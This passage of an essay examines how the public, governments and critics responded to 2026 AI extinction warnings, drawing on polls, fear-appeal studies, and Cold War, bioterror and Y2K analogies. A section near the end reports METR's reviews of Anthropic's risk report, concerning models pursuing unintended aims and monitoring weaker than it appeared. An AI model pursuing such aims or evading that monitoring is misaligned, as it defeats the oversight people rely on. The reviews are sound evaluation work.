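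All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance. Those readers were also more confident that regulation would work, which fits Witte's model. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read.

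The results for a six-month pause in AI development were different. The frightening article raised support most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want a pause. This makes sense if their hope came from hearing that others were already dealing with the problem, since they would then see less need for drastic action. So a campaigner who adds a remedy to a warning should choose it carefully. A reader who comes away believing that safety research is going well may be calmer but less likely to support the campaign.

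Readers showed little sign of resignation. Those who read only about the danger and those who read the hopeful article both said they were more likely than the control group to look for information about AI risk and to talk to someone about it, though these effects were small. The result for the first group is contrary to Witte's model, which implies that people who read only about the danger should avoid the subject.

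The experiment could easily have missed resignation, though. People answered straight after reading, and saying that one supports an agency takes little effort. The questions also supplied the missing remedy, because frightened readers could learn from a question about a federal agency what someone could do. Each tone had only one article, so some other difference between the articles may explain part of the results, and the student called much of the analysis exploratory.

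### The polls of autumn 2026

Four national polls followed the September warnings: one that Politico published on 16 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll that Associated Press reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The best earlier survey for comparison is one YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025, which SmarterArticles compares with the Politico poll.

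| Poll | Published | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico | 16 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | 18 September 2026 | AI development | Americans want to slow it, not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 September 2026 | Future AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
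| AP-NORC | 8 October 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

SmarterArticles says that the September warnings moved the poll numbers, apparently because Politico's 63 percent is higher than YouGov's 53 percent. But the two polls asked different questions, so we cannot tell from them whether belief rose or fell. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably call that a moderate risk but would not call it likely. In the Politico poll, 17 percent said that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. If the people who said "moderate" would not have said "likely" in the YouGov poll, the comparable figure is 37 percent, which is lower than YouGov's.

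The Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) blurred the wording further by reporting a judgement about the size of a risk as a fear. Quinnipiac's 73 percent measures concern, which is different again, because people can be concerned about something they think is quite unlikely.

Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and at the end of September. In September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent thought the reverse. These shares had changed little since March, despite the July break-ins and the September warnings. The question may have been too general to show the effect of those events, or people may have made up their minds about AI in daily life for other reasons.

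There was more agreement on what to do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9 percent were against. In the same poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was already good enough and that development should pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue.

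### Why so few people act

Public action has been small compared with those numbers. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people marched through London's King's Cross on 28 February 2026, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the march's two organisers, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, said that every protest was bigger than the last.

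The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the march took place in Britain six months before the warnings, while the polls surveyed Americans afterward. It still shows how small the movement was when the warnings came. By then, most Americans polled by YouGov had already said that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

Fatalism is one possible explanation for the gap, but nearly nine in ten Americans want safety standards, which a fatalist has little reason to care about. Some fatalists may still say yes to a pollster, since agreeing takes no effort. A pollster could test this by checking whether the people most certain of disaster are less interested in rules than people who are moderately worried, as Witte's critical point predicts.

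Low priority fits the evidence better than resignation. Seventeen percent of American adults is about 45 million people. If that many were almost certain that AI would soon destroy humanity, one would expect many of them to stop saving for retirement, as Nate Soares has. Some of them may expect it only in the distant future, and others may have chosen the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI. In the YouGov survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many people must think AI is both useful and dangerous.

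SmarterArticles also cites Gallup's March survey of national worries, in which health care came top and AI was not among the 16 subjects. This is poor evidence of how much people worry about AI, because Gallup asked only about the subjects on its list. Quinnipiac's results are more useful. When it asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. So Americans tend to worry more about human misuse of AI than about the danger at the centre of most extinction warnings. This is consistent with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs and children came far ahead of extinction.

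People may also have no effective way to act. Someone who thinks a treaty would work, but that her own letter would make no difference, is not a fatalist, and she is probably right about the letter. She can't buy protection as she could buy sunscreen, and AI is rarely the deciding issue in an election. A data centre, by contrast, is built in a particular place and often needs a local board's approval, so a few dozen angry neighbours can turn up to a meeting and sometimes win.

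Low priority and the lack of a channel for influencing the problem probably reinforce each other, since people seldom think much about what they can't change. A louder warning might raise the priority, but it wouldn't create a channel, and in Witte's model it could even push people past the critical point.

### When something seems certain to happen

Believing that advanced AI is inevitable may lead people to think it won't be so bad, whereas fatalists still think the outcome is bad.

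The psychologist Kristin Laurin has studied how people come to terms with things they can't avoid. In 2012 she, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons published experiments on rules that restrict people's freedom. When people learned that a restriction was certain to take effect, they viewed it more favourably than a control group did and cared less about the freedom they would lose. When they learned there was a small chance it would not take effect, they viewed it less favourably than the control group did and cared more about that freedom.

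In 2018 Laurin found the same tendency outside the laboratory. She questioned San Franciscans about a ban on plastic water bottles, people in Ontario about a smoking ban, and Americans about Donald Trump's presidency. In each case people rationalised the change more in the days after it took effect than in the days before, even though they had known it was coming.

If AI works like this, it matters a lot whether a warning leaves any doubt that dangerous AI will arrive. A speaker who asks people to resist superintelligence may weaken that request by saying it is coming by 2030. People should be more willing to object if they think there is even a small chance of stopping it. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves that chance open, whereas Dario Amodei's view in January, that slowing down was basically impossible, did not.

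A speed limit or a bottle ban is a minor nuisance, but it is hard to imagine people deciding that extinction has benefits. They would be more likely to rationalise the technology and doubt the danger. AI also has no equivalent of an inauguration day, when an expected change takes effect.

Americans have so far become more concerned about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by the middle of 2026. Among people under 30, it reached 55 percent. Over the same years, AI went from a curiosity to something people use at work and at school. If people had been coming to accept it, concern should have fallen.

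Pollsters seem hardly ever to ask directly about inevitability. Most of the questions about pace in the autumn polls were about what companies should do, so the answers can't show whether people think companies would do it. Pollsters could ask people to suppose that most governments agreed to stop the development of more powerful AI, and then ask how likely it was that somebody would build it anyway within ten years. Anyone who answered "almost certain" would come close to believing that it is inevitable. A second question, about whether safety work could still make such a system less dangerous, would distinguish fatalists from people who think the work could help.

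## What governments and rivals learn from a warning

Governments can do far more about a warning than ordinary people can, including building the dangerous technology before anyone else does. Whether they build it may depend on whom they expect it to hurt. Leaders have good reason to want a weapon that threatens only their enemies, and much less reason to want one that would also kill their own people. Past warnings about atomic bombs, germ weapons and nuclear winter differed on who would be hurt.

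### The scientists who tried to frighten America

In late 1945 many of the physicists and chemists who had built the atomic bomb began campaigning for international control of it. They argued that other countries would soon learn to make the bomb and that nobody could defend a city against it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023), William Higinbotham, a Los Alamos physicist who led their new federation, made this argument starkly in a 1946 letter to the Ad Council, which organises public-service advertising.

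The federation's first book, *One World or None*, came out the same year. It cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2007). Its contributors included generals, pundits and five Nobel prizewinners. Time's *World War III Preview* called the book a "calm, hair-raising warning" and repeated its estimate that one bomb exploding above Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. The physicist Philip Morrison, who wrote the chapter describing that explosion, had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima and set what he saw there on streets his readers knew.

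The scientists used fear on purpose. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told the readers of Collier's magazine in January 1946 that he was writing to frighten them. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, later described the aim as scaring people into being rational. Hiroshima had already convinced people that the bomb was powerful, so the scientists' campaign is a test of what fear does when people accept what a technology can do.

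In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. By the end of the year the talks were deadlocked, and the scientists' campaign faded during 1947. Smithsonian magazine puts much of the blame on disagreement and disorganisation among the scientists. Some had resisted opening their federation to colleagues who had not worked on the bomb, because they feared losing their special prestige.

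The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the bomb's early light* (1985) that the fear scientists had raised persisted after their proposal for international control failed. Frightened people who no longer expected international control wanted the United States to stay ahead of everyone else. In the terms of fear-appeal research, the scientists had presented a threat and a remedy, and when the remedy failed, the public accepted a different one from people who wanted more bombs.

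The dates weaken the strongest version of this argument. Within days of Hiroshima, President Truman promised that the countries holding the secret of the bomb would keep it until someone found a way to control the bomb, as The Nation's *Atom Bomb* reported with dismay. Stalin made his own bomb programme an urgent priority that same August. Both men acted before *One World or None* was published. In 1946 a Soviet spy ring came to light in Canada, and the former allies quarrelled over Iran and eastern Europe.

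The Soviet bomb test of 1949 frightened Americans again, more than any essay had, and the hydrogen bomb followed. The test also showed that the scientists had been right to expect a short American monopoly. Michael Krepon's history *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* records that most experts had expected the Soviets to need four or five years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, and the science administrator Vannevar Bush had expected about twenty.

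The campaign probably did not cause the arms race, because both governments had started racing before it could have influenced them. Boyer is more convincing about the public, which may have been more willing to pay for the race because the scientists had spent two years describing New York in ruins.

### Attention as a hazard

One worry about warning of germ weapons is that the warning might give someone the idea of using them. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, American officials talked more and more about terrorists using biological weapons. William Cohen, the defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to illustrate the threat from anthrax. By the end of the decade most officials in Washington accepted that the danger was real, although some specialists inside and outside the government disagreed.

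On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief about a book he had been reading on biological and chemical weapons. He said the group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns". *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message, which was found on a computer in Afghanistan after the American invasion.

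In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) called this kind of danger an "information hazard", a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards* describes an "attention hazard" as the special case in which merely drawing attention to an idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public. Anyone could have found al-Zawahiri's book in a library, but a group that wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and it can learn from its enemy's fears which ones are worth trying.

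One message is weak evidence that the warnings gave al-Qaeda the idea. A few months earlier, when Time asked Osama bin Laden about chemical and nuclear weapons, he said that acquiring weapons to defend Muslims was a religious duty. The group already wanted to kill on a large scale, so the warnings may only have shifted its interest from one method to another. Al-Zawahiri was also recommending a project to a colleague, so he may have cited the enemy's alarm because it was a persuasive argument, even if it wasn't his own reason.

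After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit, but al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack. The journalist Peter Bergen (2026) thinks that officials in the Bush administration would have been more sceptical of the group's abilities if they had known more about earlier attempts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, but its biological attacks killed nobody.

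If Bergen is right, the same talk led officials to overestimate what terrorists could do and led the terrorists to think the weapons were easier to make than they were. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes the part of the harm that came from hype. A more accurate warning, which emphasized how often such projects fail, would have encouraged al-Zawahiri less.

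Saying nothing also has drawbacks. Hospitals cannot prepare for an attack that nobody will discuss, and Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide information may conclude that it is valuable.

For AI, the hazard depends on which danger the speaker describes. A warning that chatbots could help people make pathogens might interest a terrorist like al-Zawahiri. A warning that an AI system might escape everyone's control would be of little use to him, because he could not aim such a system at anybody. It might still interest governments, which may hope to keep control where others would lose it.

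### A weapon that kills its owner

In the autumn of 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues warned that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze crops across much of the world. Sagan wrote about it in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, and the technical paper followed in Science that December. The attacker would suffer this "nuclear winter" along with the victim, so a country that destroyed its enemy's entire arsenal in a first strike might still starve.

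The nuclear winter warning reached the leaders of both the United States and the Soviet Union. In February 1985 President Reagan said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no victor "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". In a Retro Report documentary that includes Reagan's remark, the physicist Frank von Hippel says Mikhail Gorbachev has testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about the arms race. Gorbachev named Sagan as a major influence when he met Reagan in 1988, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

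But leaders' own accounts of what moved them are weak evidence. By 1988 Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, and Gorbachev had nothing to lose by praising a famous American scientist. He had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including a failing economy and the Chernobyl accident. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and papers collected by the National Security Archive show that elsewhere he called nuclear winter only "theoretically possible". In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the theory strengthened the case for policies it already had, including missile defence.

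In December 1984, before Gorbachev took power, the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* said that senior Soviet leaders knew about the nuclear winter research and that the foreign minister had reportedly been briefed on it. It predicted that the research alone would not change Soviet nuclear policy. This was partly because the science was not yet convincing, but more importantly because Soviet leaders could see no sign of the United States changing its own weapons programmes in response.

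Later models made the effect look milder, and some scientists began to call it "nuclear autumn". In The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016), the journalist Andrew Revkin said that by then the idea had "kind of already" done its job. That probably overstates the warning's influence, but it does seem to have helped leaders who already wanted to disarm. There is little sign that it made anyone want more bombs. Soviet scientists could run the climate models themselves, so their government did not have to rely on American claims about the danger.

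### Washington's reading of the AI warnings

On 11 September 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a reporter asked President Trump whether he was concerned about extinction. He said no, and that he was concerned about the "very bad position" the country would be in if it didn't win AI, according to SmarterArticles. Two days later, in Ireland, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

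On 14 September Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Unlike critics who call the warnings a shrewd sales pitch, Trump thinks the chief executives are making a business mistake.

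The president therefore believes strongly in AI's capabilities but hardly at all in its danger. The warnings did not give him the first belief, which he already held. He revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in 2025, and Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes him as an accelerationist "from the start". In September, by Basu's account, he began to treat the boom as his own and the warnings as an attack on his legacy, alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments. In the social amplification framework, a president is one of the stations that pass a warning on, and many of his supporters will have received this one from him, already labelled a hoax.

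Taking the danger seriously might not have changed his mind about the race. Suppose a government values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 0, an agreement under which nobody builds the system at 50, and a disaster that kills everyone at −1,000. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the system is equally dangerous whoever builds it. Each entry in the table is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their chances.

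| Chance of disaster if anyone builds it | Win the race | Let the rival win | Nobody builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | −10 | −100 | 50 |
| 20% | −120 | −200 | 50 |

In every row, winning is better than letting the rival win, because holding back alone does not remove the danger. So a government that thinks its rival will build the system anyway will race even if it fully believes the warning. But the warning does change how an agreement compares with winning. With no danger, winning is 50 points better than an agreement. At 10 percent danger, the agreement is 60 points better, and at 20 percent it is 170 points better.

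This model is crude. It leaves out the chance that a hurried race makes the system more dangerous, which would strengthen the case for an agreement, and the chance that the rival would cheat, which would weaken it. Still, it suggests that a warning helps most when each government believes the other has heard it too. In 1984, Soviet leaders were watching for an American response to nuclear winter and saw none, so they had little reason to believe that the American government had heard the warning.

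Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States each saw the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). The two presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The new name implies great capability without mentioning danger. Within days, Trump said he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries shared the risk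 but competition still loomed.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar drew the opposite conclusion from the president's. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of frontier models, with penalties modeled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. Since they want a ban, they evidently believe in AI's power as firmly as Trump does, but they think superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. They announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot have prompted it, although earlier ones may have.

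The bill would bind only people under American law, so it is open to the objection Truman's advisers would have raised to destroying American bombs first. In the table, it moves the United States out of the first column without ensuring that the world reaches the third. Its supporters would also need a treaty, or at least a reason to expect China to follow.

By November the president had softened, describing AI's risks as manageable, a position between calling them a hoax and warning of extinction. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's *60 Minutes*, and he seemed open to working with Democrats on them as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he said China had no such restrictions, but China has required security reviews of public chatbots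 since 2023.

Voters are a more likely cause of the change than Coxon or Amodei. The interview aired five days after elections in which Republicans lost the House, the Senate and several statewide offices in states they usually win, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). AI had become a liability in that campaign, mainly because of data centres and electricity bills. The warnings may have influenced the president indirectly by adding to the public's dislike of AI, but voters also held the war in Iran and other things against his party.

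## Who gives the warning, and what false alarms cost

President Trump dismissed the September warnings as a hoax, but Senator Bernie Sanders treated them as an admission. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". An admission is convincing because it hurts the person who makes it, so the warnings don't count as admissions if they help the chief executives sell AI, as many critics think. Because most listeners can't judge for themselves how close dangerous AI is, they have to decide how far to trust the person warning them.

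### How self-interest weakens a warning

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that dangerous AI is near, say within ten years. She then hears a warning from an independent scientist, who would warn 60 percent of the time if it were near and 10 percent of the time if it were not. In 100 such situations, dangerous AI is near in 30, and the scientist warns in 18 of them. It is not near in the other 70, and he warns in seven. So 18 of his 25 warnings are right:

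chance after the warning = (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

Now suppose the speaker profits from warning, and so warns 50 percent of the time even when dangerous AI is not near. He still gives 18 correct warnings, but he also gives 35 false ones. Only 18 of the 53 are right, so although he may be telling the truth, his warning should raise the listener's estimate that dangerous AI is near from 30 percent to just 34.

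| Speaker | Warns if it is near | Warns if it is not | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Profits from warning | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 1% | 93% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a person's motive matters only to the extent that it leads to false warnings. People who lose something by giving a warning will often keep quiet, but the warnings they do give are very convincing.

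Sanders puts the chief executives in the third row, the critics put them in the second, and the evidence from investors doesn't settle who is right. A listener who thinks a speaker is equally likely to be independent or profiting should end up at 46 percent.

Hearing from more speakers helps only if they reach their views separately. Five independent warnings from people in the second row would bring the listener's estimate to 52 percent. But colleagues at one laboratory see the same data and talk to one another, so five warnings from them may provide little more evidence than one. This also applies, to a lesser extent, to the 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

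### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

A Politico poll asked Americans about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half said the leaders genuinely believed it, and 26 percent said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the poll from 13 to 15 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll began the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, when the leaders may have looked unusually sincere.

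Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the doubters a "loud minority". But the poll treated belief and marketing as alternatives, and a warning can be both. Sincerity rules out false warnings made out of greed, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the average manager, who uses AI mostly for searches and emails, with the Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day and spends nights and weekends discussing it with fellow obsessives. The employee knows far more about what AI can do but hears less disagreement.

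Campaigners who rely on other people's warnings may face the same doubts those warnings do. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round of research in which the testers told people to worry about catastrophic risk because others had warned of it. The argument didn't make the risk seem plausible. People may have distrusted those who gave the warnings, or they may have wanted reasons to believe the risk was real. The same people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they were worried.

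### Anthropic's six-week delay

A speaker suspected of profiting can win back trust with a costly signal, and the delay Amodei announced on 30 November may be one. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

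Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected less from the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) gives their median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed only one stage of training and continued the rest of its research.

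Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The forecasters think this would do more. They estimate that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These estimates describe what the world gains, but whether a signal is costly depends on what the sender loses. A company that released a model six weeks late might lose many customers while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives, or it might lose very little. In the forum thread *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another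 expected an insider to expose the pause if it were a sham. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Anthropic is sincere or insincere, and that a sincere company would announce such a delay 30 percent of the time. If the delay is cheap enough that an insincere company would announce it 20 percent of the time, she should now be 60 percent confident that Anthropic is sincere. If it is so expensive that an insincere company would announce it only 3 percent of the time, she should be 91 percent confident. So she needs to know how much the delay cost, which outsiders can't yet tell. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The announcement would have been a stronger signal before the IPO, when it might have lowered the offering price.

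Amodei's own theory makes such signals harder to interpret. He describes a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and press coverage, until rivals copy them. To speed this up, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If this works, it is good for safety across the industry. But the recruits a practice attracts offset part of its cost, so an insincere company might adopt it too.

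Amodei adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

Some people who share Amodei's fears found the signal insultingly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he revised this to 85.

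### Asking someone else to check

People who can't trust an AI company may trust an outsider who has examined it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

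Here Anthropic had an interest in being reassuring, because a company that sells models wants people to think its present ones are safe, whatever it says about future AI. Listeners should therefore discount its reassurances as well as its warnings. METR's reason for agreeing is not very reassuring either. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

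The October review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic neither vetoed the review nor removed anything from it, which is some evidence of good faith, but readers would never see a review that a company had vetoed.

METR saw far more internal data for a second review in November, and had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

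In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered its title question with a flat no. METR has about 35 employees, shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and accepts free use of their models, though not cash. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The objections about size and authority seem right, but the reviews that followed weaken the objection about independence, since METR criticised Anthropic's evidence quite sharply.

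METR can examine existing models, but no evaluator can check whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030. People mostly have to wait to see whether such predictions come true, and then they remember who was wrong.

### Tornadoes and icy roads

In the example above, 28 percent of the independent scientist's warnings are false, as are 66 percent of the profiting speaker's. The share is even higher for American tornado warnings, at about 75 percent. People are still right to take shelter, since half an hour in a cellar is a small inconvenience and a tornado can kill them. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* makes the same point about earthquake alerts, which are useful only where missing an earthquake does more harm than a false alert, so their users must accept some false ones.

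A town that can salt its roads for $1,000, and would lose $6,000 if they froze untreated, should salt them whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. If the chance were always just above one in six, nearly five in six saltings would turn out to be unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a listener who puts the chance of danger from AI at 34 percent after hearing a self-interested speaker may still have good reason to support an inexpensive precaution.

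But people may not reason like this, and may start to ignore an alarm that is often wrong. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the United States using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people and injured between 14 and 32 percent more, other things being equal. Warning people earlier saved about as many lives as reducing false alarms did, so forecasters could not reduce casualties just by warning more or less readily.

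Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe what people did when they heard the warnings. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the meteorologist James Spann blames false alarms for deaths in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2011, when almost 80 percent of the city's warnings were false. That rate is barely above the national average, so false alarms alone can't explain why Birmingham did so badly.

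LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the cry-wolf effect in a laboratory. Their 354 participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were either very common or very rare. Reducing false alarms slightly made no clear difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved decisions, and people followed the advice more often. The cry-wolf effect was real but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

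Later work suggests that people outside the laboratory may not track how often warnings are false. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents thought 39 percent of local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 percent. The true figure did not predict whether they had taken shelter or made other preparations. After a false alarm, people mostly expected to feel relieved, and 58 percent said they would be more likely to heed the next warning.

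These were people's stated intentions, and their actual behavior may be less responsible. An earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues discuss, found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The findings are mixed, but false alarms probably do some damage, though less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

What happened in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, is closer to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Its evacuation alarm went off by mistake so often that the mayor, who drove to the evacuation site each time, found that nobody else was coming. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." Everybody in Carnation could tell when the town's one alarm was wrong, but tornado warnings are harder to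 judge because a storm often does arrive and a tornado may have touched down a few miles away.

Staying silent can also draw criticism. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes the 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, which people later judged justified even though no major eruption followed. The authorities' failure to warn the public about Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia has been criticized for decades.

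### The year-2000 problem

Sometimes a warning looks like a false alarm because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might have taken "00" to mean 1900. Programmers had known about this for decades, and in the 1990s they warned that banks, power grids and airlines might fail. Governments and companies paid for repairs, and the consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion.

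Very little went wrong on the day. Planes flew and the power stayed on, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. But there were some real failures. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, who then received the wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

The quiet New Year of 2000 hardly helps to decide who was right about Y2K, because it was very likely whether engineers had repaired most of the programs in time or there had never been much danger. Countries that did less repair work provide better evidence. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less than the United States and had few serious problems, and the economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that much of the repair work had been unnecessary. Others reply that those countries depended less on computers and used software that American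 suppliers had already repaired. Both sides are probably partly right. The danger was real, but in many cases it may have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

Some of the people who warned of the year-2000 problem were consultants who sold the repairs, so listeners had the same reason for suspicion that they have with AI companies. But listeners did not have to trust the consultants, because an engineer could set a computer's clock forward and watch an unrepaired program fail. Nobody can test a warning about future AI this way.

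Outsiders published a copy of the full GPT-2 model while OpenAI was withholding it, and little harm followed, much as little went wrong in Italy after it did less to prepare for Y2K. Claude Mythos is more like the United States in 1999, because companies used it to make repairs. If those repairs prevent serious attacks, the warning about Mythos will look more exaggerated than it was.

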